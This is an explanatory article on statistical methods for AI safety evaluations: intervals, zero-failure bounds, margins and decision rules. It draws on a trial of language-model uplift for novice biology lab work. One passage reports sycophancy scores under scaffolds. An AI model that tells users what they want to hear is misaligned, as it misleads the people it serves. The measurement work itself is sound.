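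They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior (how plausible each failure rate was before the test) and update it with the results. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible at the start, the 50-prompt data give a probability of about 95% that the new model fails more often than the old one. That probability depends on the prior, and this one is odd for rare harms because it treats a failure rate near 50% as being as plausible as one near 0.1%. When Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals with wrong priors, they generally still did no worse than the standard ones. Of the methods they tried on small tests with related questions, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping was reliable at every sample size.

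*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) extends methods for calculating uncertainty intervals from few trials to other measures, including Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Pass@k is useful for assessing misuse because someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will produce at least one about 10% of the time.

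### Official guidance in 2026

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a guide to the statistics of AI benchmarks. According to the guide, an accuracy score can measure how well a model does on the questions in a test, or estimate how well it would do on the much larger set of questions like them. The estimate is less certain because the test contains only some of those questions.

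Miller's formulas are for estimating how a model would perform on the larger set of questions that a benchmark samples. If an analyst uses the simplest of them for the benchmark's fixed set of questions, the interval will be too wide. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the larger one. A developer that reports a rise in harmful replies should say which set the claim covers. For safety, the larger set is nearly always the relevant one, because users write their own prompts.

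NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. The method usually gives narrower intervals but needs more assumptions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies a similar approach to AI agents, using 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks. It separates lasting differences between models from the effects of the benchmark, the tasks and the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools). Some models do better on certain benchmarks or with certain scaffolds, which can change their ranking even if their average ability stays the same. An interval based on one benchmark and one scaffold doesn't include this variation, even if testers add more tasks.

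### What zero failures show

Safety tests often end with no failures at all, which is where the standard formula is least use. Suppose the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

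| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

So 1,000 clean trials still allow a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. But a model that fails once in 1,000 trials on average would pass all 1,000 trials 37% of the time. Software that reports a two-sided 95% interval will give an upper end nearer to 3.7/$n$, because it allows only a 2.5% risk of error on each side.

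"Uses" here means uses like the test prompts. If the testers sent only harmful requests, and one real conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, a million conversations would include about 1,000 harmful requests and at most about three failures. But real users may ask in ways the testers didn't think of, and the bound does not cover those.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader catches every failure. If the 1,000 prompts are ten rewordings each of 100 requests, and the model always treats the rewordings alike, there are only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3%. If the grader misses half of all harmful replies, the bound doubles. A developer that reports "no failures in 1,000 trials" should add the bound, because the claim is much weaker than it sounds.

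### The Active Site trial

A trial by Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, shows how much an estimate with its interval can add to a verdict, and where such an estimate falls short. In the summer of 2025, Active Site tested whether language models help novices do the laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

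The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. After four hours of training in using language models, everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August, with no instruction except in safety. They had to work out which methods and materials to use, and could try each task as often as they liked.

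The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid (pipetting), growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. All of them used harmless materials. The researchers registered in advance that their main outcome was success at the three middle tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
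|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 of 76 (78%) | 63 of 77 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 of 76 (18%) | 12 of 77 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 of 76 (12%) | 14 of 77 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 5 of 76 (7%) | 8 of 77 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **All three middle tasks** | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

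The risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so 1 means no difference. The p-value for the main outcome was 0.759. It is that high partly because the test was only for improvement, and slightly fewer people succeeded with the models than without them. The p-value for cell culture was 0.059.

The cell culture result shows why people want to stop labelling results as significant or not. When Hong and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 128 participants who met the attendance requirement, the p-value fell to 0.025, which made the result significant, but the risk ratio only rose from 1.25 to 1.28. A reader who looked only at significance would think the finding had changed from "no effect" to "effect", even though the estimated effect was almost the same.

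The models helped least with molecular cloning, where they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Why the trial had less power than planned

The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the three middle tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. But the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had predicted that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did.

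Only nine people finished in total. If two more people with models had finished, the risk ratio in the main comparison would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. Using the success rates they observed, the researchers calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling.

### Three headlines from the same data

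The headline "no significant difference" is accurate for the main outcome and for each of the four later tasks when the analysis includes everyone. But the interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting completion by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. People who take the headline to mean that models don't help are making the same mistake as some readers of OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4.

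"Probably a modest benefit" rests mainly on an analysis that Hong and colleagues added after they saw how few people had finished. They fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks and estimated that people with language models are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. (This interval also ends at 2.62 by coincidence.) Other results also suggest a benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with language models reached the step, and this group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

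Pooling the tasks uses information that the main test left out. For example, dozens of people succeeded at cell culture, but their success counted towards the main outcome only if they also completed the next two tasks. The Bayesian model also accounts for differences in participants' skill. But it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, and pulls each estimate towards a common average. For the three middle tasks together, the raw ratio is 0.79 but the model's estimate is 1.32, so this assumption changes the direction of the result.

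The figure of 1.42 also assumes that these five tasks represent others the researchers did not test. The tasks were not separate experiments either, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. Hong and colleagues got similar pooled estimates from other versions of the statistical model, which is somewhat reassuring. But they chose the analysis after seeing the problem it was meant to solve, so it is better used as a reason to run another trial than as a substitute for the main result.

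The claim "large uplift unlikely" is based on the upper end of the pooled interval, which makes an average effect above 2.62 times improbable. Whether this rules out a "large" effect depends on the scale. The trial was designed to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. That is a ratio of 2.15, which both intervals include. It is also a difference of 21.6 percentage points, which is well above the main outcome's interval of −9.9 to 6.9. So the trial is strong evidence against a rise in completions of the size it was designed to detect, but it doesn't rule out a doubling from a very low starting point.

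The abstract combines all three messages, saying that the models did not substantially increase completion but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". This seems a fair summary, as long as readers take "associated" as a weaker claim than "caused".

### Why the result is not a worst case

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The language models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones, including some built for biology, make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences and protocols. The participants were beginners who often didn't use the models well. Some barely used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a cell culture can be a good way to ask what has gone wrong. Models might help more if the users were more skilled, or if software connected the models to automated laboratory equipment.

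The work in the trial was easier in some ways than it would be for a real attacker, because the laboratory was already equipped and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish. These differences do not affect the width of the interval.

### Dropping hypothesis tests altogether

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) go further than most supporters of intervals, arguing that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for studies of this kind because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They prefer taking several well-defined measurements at each stage and studying how the AI helps.

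In Hong and colleagues' pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten participants with no laboratory experience tried to put a gene into bacteria and have them produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with an AI model finished, against one of the five without. Hong and colleagues also recorded 22 steps of the work, which revealed progress that the completion rate missed. Even with this detail, a report of the result needs an interval. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates, by Newcombe's method, runs from about −16 to 73 percentage points, so the evidence is weaker than "60% against 20%" suggests.

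### Which values matter

Deciding which values in an interval would be harmful enough to act on requires information beyond the interval itself. Suppose models do make novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people would try to misuse the models, how many tasks they would have to complete and how much damage a success would do. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to novices counts as meaningful.

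More data would not settle whether a rise of 0.02 points matters. The interval from the million-prompt comparison is already very narrow, and the answer still depends on what the extra replies contain.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers to check that a benchmark has enough questions to detect the differences they care about, but leaves the interpretation of results outside its scope. If nobody has said beforehand which differences matter, a developer can stress the reassuring end of a wide interval and a critic the alarming end, and both will be describing the data accurately.

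## Testing against a minimum effect set in advance

A developer and its critics can avoid arguing over the two ends of an interval if they agree, before the test, on the minimum important effect, which is the smallest rise in harmful replies that would change the decision about the model. Statisticians call this number the margin when they use it in a test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a comparison of AI methods, instead defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and fixes it before anyone sees the data.

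### Which side has to prove its case

Every significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data contradict it. So far the null has been that two models fail equally often. People who favor margins would replace it with the claim that the rise in the failure rate is no larger than the margin, which requires a critic to produce strong evidence of an important flaw, or with the claim that the rise is at least that large. In the second case, the developer has to produce strong evidence that there is no such flaw.

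The choice of null matters most when the evidence is weak. In the 50-prompt comparison, harmful replies rose from 4% to 14%. With a margin of 5 points, the p-value is 0.19 for the first null (the true increase is at most 5 points) and 0.81 for the second (it is at least 5 points), so neither can be rejected. The developer can therefore keep treating the model as acceptable if the test uses the first null, but not if it uses the second. Using fewer prompts makes both nulls harder to reject, which helps the developer under the first and hurts it under the second.

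Many real comparisons are this weak. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between language models and their compressed versions. With a margin of 2 points of accuracy, about 71% were undecided, meaning they showed no significant difference but had too few questions to show that the difference was under 2 points. Singh then audited 16 public claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None stated a margin in advance, and ten gave no number, only words such as "negligible".

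The second null seems to us the right default when deciding whether to release a model that might do serious harm, because the developer decides how large the test is. It is less practical for screening hundreds of behaviors, because every behavior tested with only a few prompts would count as a possible important flaw, and engineers couldn't tell which to look at first.

### The tests and their formulas

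Let $\Delta$ be the true rise in the rate of harmful replies, $d$ the observed rise, $SE$ its standard error and $m$ the margin. The first two tests below use the same statistic:

$$z = \frac{d - m}{SE}$$

A minimum-effect test has the null $\Delta \le m$. It rejects the null when $z$ is above 1.645, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%. One can think of the test as adding the margin $m$ to the old model's failure rate and then checking whether the new model is still worse. *Sensei*, a tool for planning studies of cell types, describes the test this way.

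A non-inferiority test rejects the null hypothesis $\Delta \ge m$ when $z$ is below −1.645. Medical researchers use it to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the standard one. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) gives the example of CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The margin was a rise of 8 percentage points in the share of children who needed treatment again. The observed rise was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the trial established non-inferiority. A "non-inferior" model may well be worse than the old one, but by less than the margin.

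An equivalence test is for showing that two models differ by less than the margin in either direction. The usual method is "two one-sided tests", or TOST, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists. The analyst calculates

$$z_L = \frac{d + m}{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad z_U = \frac{d - m}{SE}$$

and concludes that the models are equivalent if $z_L$ is above 1.645 and $z_U$ is below −1.645. The second condition is the non-inferiority test. In safety testing it is usually the only one that matters, since nobody would hold back a model for giving fewer harmful replies. The full equivalence test suits claims that nothing has changed, such as those about compressed models.

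A single 90% confidence interval gives the results of all three tests, with a 5% risk of error at each end. The rise is larger than the margin if the whole interval lies above it, and smaller if the whole interval lies below it. An interval that crosses the margin is inconclusive, and *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) tells doctors to read it that way. Equivalence requires the whole interval to lie below the margin and above $-m$.

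The Bayesian version uses a region of practical equivalence, the range of differences from $-m$ to $m$. The analyst uses a prior and the data to calculate the probabilities that the true difference lies inside, above or below this region. A common rule is to draw a conclusion only if one of these probabilities exceeds 0.95.

### A rise from 1.0% to 1.3%

Suppose harmful replies rise from 1.0% to 1.3% and the developer has set a margin of 0.5 percentage points. The table shows the results for two test sizes. The last row assumes that all failure rates were equally plausible before the test.

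| | 10,000 prompts per model | 40,000 prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, old and new model | 100 and 130 | 400 and 520 |
| Standard error of the rise | 0.151 points | 0.075 points |
| P-value if there were no true difference | 0.047 | 0.00007 |
| 90% interval for the rise | 0.05 to 0.55 points | 0.18 to 0.42 points |
| P-value for the null "0.5 points or more" | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| P-value for the null "0.5 points or less" | 0.91 | 0.996 |
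| Probability that the difference is within 0.5 points | 0.91 | 0.996 |

With 10,000 prompts per model, the rise is statistically significant, so an ordinary test would flag it. But the interval crosses the margin, so the evaluation neither establishes nor rules out an important flaw. The developer would have had to observe a rise of less than about 0.25 points to show that the true rise was below the margin, and a critic would have needed an observed rise of more than about 0.77 points to show that it was above. A result between those values is inconclusive, and more prompts would be needed to resolve it.

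With 40,000 prompts and the same failure rates, the whole interval lies between zero and the margin. The new model is worse, but its failure rate rose by less than the developer said would matter. The ordinary p-value fell from 0.047 to 0.00007, so someone who looked only at that would have become more alarmed, even though the case for an important flaw got weaker.

This conclusion depends on a well-chosen margin. In a service that handles 100 million prompts like these, a rise of 0.3 percentage points means 300,000 more harmful replies. Small rises can also add up. If five releases in a row each add 0.3 points, each could pass when compared with its predecessor, yet the failure rate would rise from 1.0% to 2.5%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) similarly warns that its results do not put a limit on small effects that accumulate over repeated runs. A developer can guard against this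 by comparing each new model with both its predecessor and a fixed older model.

### How many prompts a margin requires

To pass a non-inferiority test, the observed rise has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin. If the true rise is $\delta$, the observed rise will be less than $\delta + 0.84\,SE$ about 80% of the time. For 80% power, the developer therefore needs

$$\delta + 0.84\,SE \le m - 1.645\,SE$$

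Putting in the formula for the standard error and solving for the number of prompts per model gives

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(m - \delta)^2}$$

In the example, this comes to about 35,000 prompts per model. With 10,000 prompts per model, the developer had only a 38% chance of showing that a true rise of 0.3 points was below the margin, compared with an 84% chance with 40,000.

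| Margin | Prompts per model if both fail 1.0% of the time | Prompts per model if the true rise is 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 1,200 | 2,900 |
| 0.5 points | 4,900 | 35,000 |
| 0.4 points | 7,700 | 141,000 |
| 0.35 points | 10,000 | 562,000 |
| 0.3 points | 13,600 | No number is enough |

If the models are equally safe, halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. If the new model is slightly worse, the number grows much faster, and without limit as the margin shrinks toward the true rise. A developer that plans its test assuming no difference will often get an undecided result.

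Proving that a flaw is important also takes many prompts. If the true rise is 1 point, a critic needs about 1,800 prompts per model to show that it is above zero and about 7,300 to show that it is above 0.5 points.

Giving both models the same prompts, as Miller recommends, reduces the number needed, especially when the two models rarely disagree. If only the old model fails on 0.3% of prompts and only the new one fails on 0.6%, the example needs about 14,000 prompts instead of 35,000. Singh uses this approach to calculate how many questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, are needed to show that a compressed model is equivalent to the original. A margin of 3 points requires 962 questions, 2 points requires 2,164 and 1 point requires 8,656. These figures are somewhat low because the formula uses 0.84, which gives 80% power for a one-sided test but only 60% for two-sided equivalence.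 Lakens uses 1.28 instead, which would raise the 2-point figure to about 3,000.

Some safety limits apply to the failure rate itself rather than to a rise in it. Kaur compares an elevated harm rate with an acceptable rate half as high, and asks how many failure-free prompts would shift the odds tenfold towards the acceptable rate. It takes 458 if the rates are 1% and 0.5%. The same formula gives about 4,600 for rates a tenth as large, and about 460,000 if the elevated rate is 1 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that evaluators stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

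### Margins in machine learning research

Machine learning researchers have used margins for at least a decade, mostly to compare accuracy. *Time for a change* (Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) proposed treating two classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) as practically equivalent if their average accuracy differs by less than 1 percentage point. It made 540 comparisons by testing five classifiers in pairs on 54 data sets. In one comparison, the probability was 79% that the second classifier was better by more than a point, 13% that the first was, and 9% that the two were within a point of each other. The method gives no verdict here because none of these probabilities reaches 95%.

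An ordinary significance test found no significant difference in 341 of the 540 comparisons. The Bayesian method found the classifiers equivalent in only 74 of these and was inconclusive in the other 267. More than half of the 74 came from one pair, a decision tree and a slightly modified version of that tree. The method confirmed that 142 of the 199 significant differences were larger than 1 point.

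Training the same algorithm twice gives different results, because the starting values and the split of the data vary at random. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) therefore estimates the probability that algorithm A beats algorithm B across such variations. It calls A better if the confidence interval for this probability lies above 0.5 and its upper end exceeds 0.75, a threshold that separated random fluctuations from published improvements in its five case studies. In simulations, this rule missed about 30% of meaningful improvements and had a false positive rate of about 5%. The common practice of comparing averages against a fixed threshold missed about 90%.

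This is a weaker requirement than a minimum-effect test, which would need the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.75. The criterion also has little to do with harm. If one model gave 0.01 points more harmful replies than another every time they were trained, its probability of being worse would be 100%. Bouthillier and colleagues also point out that their method doesn't apply to finished models available only through an online service, which is how outside evaluators access most frontier models.

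Evaluators may also want to stop a test early if a model is clearly dangerous. Checking an ordinary test after every result raises the rate of false alarms, just as testing many behaviors does. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (Shim, 2025) presents a test that allows continuous checking. After each result, the analyst calculates the ratio of how well the data fit a wide range of possible effects to how well they fit only effects inside the margin. When this ratio reaches 20, the analyst can stop and conclude that the effect is larger than the margin, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

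Shim's test puts the burden of proof on the critic, since its null hypothesis is that the effect is too small to matter. It allows stopping early to report a large effect, but not to report that there is none. It assumes that results follow a bell curve with a known spread, and one step in the argument for its error rate relies on simulation. The version most useful for safety, which looks only for a change for the worse, worked in simulations but has no proof yet.

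*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds, and registered a margin of 2 points in advance. Two kinds of scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both effects were statistically significant but small enough to pass the equivalence test, like the 40,000-prompt result above. A third kind, which splits a question into parts for several copies of the model, lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), well past the margin. Much of that drop may have occurred because the scaffold removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so even a large and certain effect on a score doesn't necessarily mean that the model became less safe.

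Averages can also hide important effects. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The two changes average to a rise of 1 point, which is inside the margin. A developer should therefore apply the margin to each model and each kind of harm it cares about.

### JudgeSense and its threshold of 0.02

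In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) used a minimum-effect test to check whether language models that grade other models' replies give the same verdict when the instructions are reworded. Each of 25 graders judged the same items twice under each of two wordings. A grader's result is how often its verdicts agree across the two wordings minus how often they agree when the prompt is identical. The subtraction removes the grader's ordinary randomness.

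Testing this result against zero would reveal little. If the two wordings change a grader's probabilities at all, the expected loss of agreement is above zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this makes the usual null hypothesis false before anyone collects data. They therefore declared a loss of less than 0.02, or 2 percentage points, too small to matter.

| Task | Average loss of agreement | P-value for the null "0.02 or less" | Shown to exceed 0.02 |
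|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence | 0.181 | 0.0008 | Yes |
| Judging whether a statement is true | 0.057 | 0.0076 | Yes |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 0.045 | 0.0416 | No |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | 0.034 | 0.1055 | No |

All four losses were significantly different from zero, but only two were shown to exceed the threshold. The third p-value is below 0.05 but was not significant after correcting for running four tests. The analysis also accounted for the tendency of graders from the same company to behave alike. Without that adjustment, all four tasks would have passed.

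Bellibatlu and colleagues disclose two weaknesses in the study. They set the threshold after seeing the first grader's results, so those results could have influenced it. Based on their published standard errors, the coherence result would still pass with a threshold of 0.09, but the result for true statements would fail at 0.03. This criticism therefore matters much less for the coherence finding.

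Many of the individual comparisons also had too little data. In 36 of the 87 usable combinations of grader and task, the observed loss was smaller than the smallest loss the test could reliably detect. This count understates the problem, because the test needs to detect losses as small as the threshold of 0.02. Judging by the widths of the published intervals, only a handful of the combinations could do so reliably. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore decline to call the relevance result a null, and base their main claims on the averages. An earlier version of the study, with three graders from one company, reported no effect for true statements, but the larger study contradicted this.

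### Is the margin arbitrary?

Critics of margins object that there is often no good reason to choose one number over another. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) also uses a 1-point region and concedes that the region has no uniquely correct limits. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, found no substantive basis for its margin and fell back on a standardized difference of 0.10.

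Some researchers set the margin according to their budget. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) uses a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, partly because 0.1 would have needed impractically large samples. Lakens similarly suggests that psychologists with no better basis set the margin at the smallest effect their study can reliably detect. In safety testing, this approach would reward developers for spending less. With 50 prompts per model, as in the earlier example, the margin would be about 18 percentage points. Lakens considers cost–benefit analysis or theory a better basis, and medical researchers have developed several ways to justify a margin.

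Choosing a margin does require a judgment about what matters, but so does releasing a model after seeing a rise of 0.3 points. The developer has judged that rise acceptable, whether or not it says so. The usual 0.05 threshold for p-values is also a convention, and it has no connection with harm. If a developer publishes its margin, outsiders can at least argue that 0.5 points is too much.

### Can a developer choose the margin to suit the result?

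Small changes in a margin can reverse a conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language model designs by their prediction error. With a margin of 0.02, five pairs counted as equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten did. In the example with 10,000 prompts, a developer that saw that the interval ended at 0.55 points and then announced a margin of 0.6 could declare the new model non-inferior.

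Singh registered a margin of 2 points in advance, and under it one of the audited claims rested on too few questions. A different reading of the rules replaced the margin with the largest difference each source reported, which raised the count to five, later revised to four. Singh published the figure of four but withdrew it ten days later because those differences were results, not limits set in advance. Under the registered margin, the count was again one.

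The best protection is to register the margin before the test. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that government AI safety institutes run a secure registry for studies of dangerous capabilities and have independent experts review the methods before researchers collect data. It also recommends designing these studies to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, instead of the usual 80%.

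If nobody set a margin in advance, evaluators can still report the smallest margin that the data would have passed, which *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls an exclusion bound. In the example, the developer could write that the data rule out a rise of 0.55 points or more with 10,000 prompts, and of 0.42 or more with 40,000. The developer couldn't claim from this alone that the rise is too small to matter. In that study, one comparison could exclude only effects above 0.427 standard deviations. That bound was too large to be reassuring, and the study treats the comparison as inconclusive.

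### What a sharp line leaves out

With a margin of 0.5 points, rises of 0.49 and 0.51 get different verdicts, although the harm is almost the same. Intervals of 0.18 to 0.42 and 0.44 to 0.49 get the same verdict, because both lie below the margin. Benavoli and colleagues accept that reducing a result to a verdict loses information, but defend doing so when researchers have many comparisons to make and know what information they are losing.

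Researchers can easily avoid most of the loss by publishing the estimate and interval next to the verdict. They can also repeat the test with other margins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points and adds results for 3 and 7. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale and adds 5 and 7. This is less informative than adding a smaller margin, because any result that passes at 3 also passes at 5 and 7.

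A harder problem is that a margin treats all rises above it as equally bad. A model fails whether the rise is 0.51 points or 5, though the larger rise means about ten times as many extra harmful replies. The rule of acting at 95% probability has a similar problem. Benavoli and colleagues show that it is the best policy if a wrong verdict is 20 times as bad as no verdict and all wrong verdicts are equally bad. Those assumptions may be close enough for comparing the accuracy of two classifiers, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, wrongly clearing a model could be far worse than wrongly holding one back.

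## Weighing expected harm instead of using a cut-off

Decision theorists would include the losses from both mistakes in the rule for releasing a model. Under their rule, a developer lists its possible actions, works out the expected loss from each (every possible loss multiplied by its probability, then added up) and chooses the action with the lowest total. The rule doesn't use a significance level or a margin, but it does need probabilities and losses, which can be hard to find.

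### The rule for holding a model back

Suppose a model either has a serious flaw or does not, and the developer puts the probability of a flaw at $p$. Wrongly holding back a sound model costs $C$, mainly in benefits that users go without. Wrongly releasing a flawed one costs $L$. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected loss is $pL$ from releasing the model and $(1-p)C$ from holding it. Holding is better when

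$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should hold the model when a flaw is more likely than not. If $L$ is 99 times $C$, it should hold the model whenever the probability of a flaw is above 1%, even though most models with a 2% probability of a flaw, for example, would be fine.

A developer can use this rule to decide cases that the earlier rules left open. In the 50-prompt comparison, harmful replies rose from 4% to 14%, but the rise was not statistically significant. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is about an 80% probability that the true rise exceeds 5 points. A developer that counts such a rise as a serious flaw should hold the model unless wrongly holding it would be more than four times as bad as wrongly releasing it. In the comparison with 10,000 prompts per model and a margin of 0.5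 points, the test of the margin was inconclusive. The probability of a rise above the margin was about 9%, so the developer should hold the model if $L$ is more than about ten times $C$.

The decision depends on whose losses the formula counts. The developer loses revenue when it holds a model back, while users and bystanders suffer most of the harm from a bad release. A developer that counts only its own losses will set $L$ too low and release models too often. Outsiders can check this only if the developer publishes the probabilities and losses it used along with its decision.

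### Claxton and the Alzheimer's drug

The best-known argument for dropping significance tests from such decisions comes from health economics. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should adopt whichever treatment has the higher expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, worked through an example with the Alzheimer's drug donepezil.

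They simulated the progress of patients with mild disease over about four years, with and without the drug. They valued a quality-adjusted life-year (a year in full health, or a longer period in worse health) at \$50,000 and subtracted the costs of care. The drug's average net benefit was \$1,220 per patient. This estimate was very uncertain, with a standard deviation of \$2,168 and only a 68% probability that the drug was worth its cost. The result is not statistically significant by the usual standards, so a health service that relied on significance would not adopt the drug, even though no treatment had only a 32% chance of being the better option. Across an estimated 872,000 American patients, that choice would give up about \$1.06 billion in expected net benefit, equivalent to some 21,000 quality-adjusted life-years.

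Claxton and colleagues argue that the health service cannot wait for certainty, because it has to give patients one treatment or the other in the meantime. They consider it a historical accident that one option is current practice, and see no reason to put the burden of proof on the other. The same argument applies to choosing between an old AI model and a new one. People use one or the other while the developer waits for a statistically significant result, so by waiting the developer is already choosing between them.

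The argument has an exception for decisions that are hard to undo. Claxton and colleagues would account for this by adjusting the net benefit, not by returning to significance tests. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Releasing a downloadable model therefore has an extra downside, because the developer gives up the chance to withdraw it based on what it learns later.

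### Manski and choices without agreed probabilities

The economist Charles Manski reaches a similar conclusion without requiring anyone to assign a probability to a flaw. *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* (Manski, 2019) argues that researchers who use trials to choose treatments should replace hypothesis testing with statistical decision theory. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives three reasons, from his earlier work with Aleksey Tetenov. Trials conventionally allow a 5% chance of a false positive and a 10–20% chance of a false negative, but the theory of testing doesn't justify those numbers. Tests also don't account for how much patients lose when an error occurs, and the standard theory covers only two treatments at a time.

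The first complaint is even stronger in safety testing. The same convention lets evaluators miss a harmful change up to four times as often as they raise a false alarm, yet missing a danger is usually the worse mistake, as OpenAI noted in its GPT-4 study.

Manski recommends minimax regret. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best action one could have chosen knowing the truth. The decision maker finds the largest possible regret for each action and picks the action with the smallest one. In the release example, the largest regret is $L$ for releasing and $C$ for holding, so a developer with no further evidence should hold the model if $L$ is greater than $C$.

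The answer is less drastic if the developer can release the model to a fraction $f$ of users. If both costs grow in proportion to the number of users affected, the largest regret is either $fL$ or $(1-f)C$. The larger of these is as small as possible when the two are equal, which gives

$$f = \frac{C}{C+L}$$

When $L$ is 99 times $C$, the developer would start with 1% of users. This is a decent argument for staged releases when harm depends on how many people use the model, but it fails when one person's misuse is enough to cause a disaster.

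Minimax regret can also show that a small test is more useful than it looks. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling e-optimal treatment rules*, look for trials large enough that the expected result comes within a chosen distance of the best treatment's, whatever the treatments' true effects. Suppose a developer tests two models on 50 prompts each and always picks the one with fewer harmful replies. In the worst case, the true difference is about 7.5 percentage points and the developer picks the worse model 23% of the time, so the average loss is about 1.7 points. The average loss is lower if the true difference is larger, because the developer rarely picks the worse model, and also if it is smaller, because the worse model is then only slightly worse. Whether 1.7 points is acceptable depends on what the failures are.

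### When more testing is worth its cost

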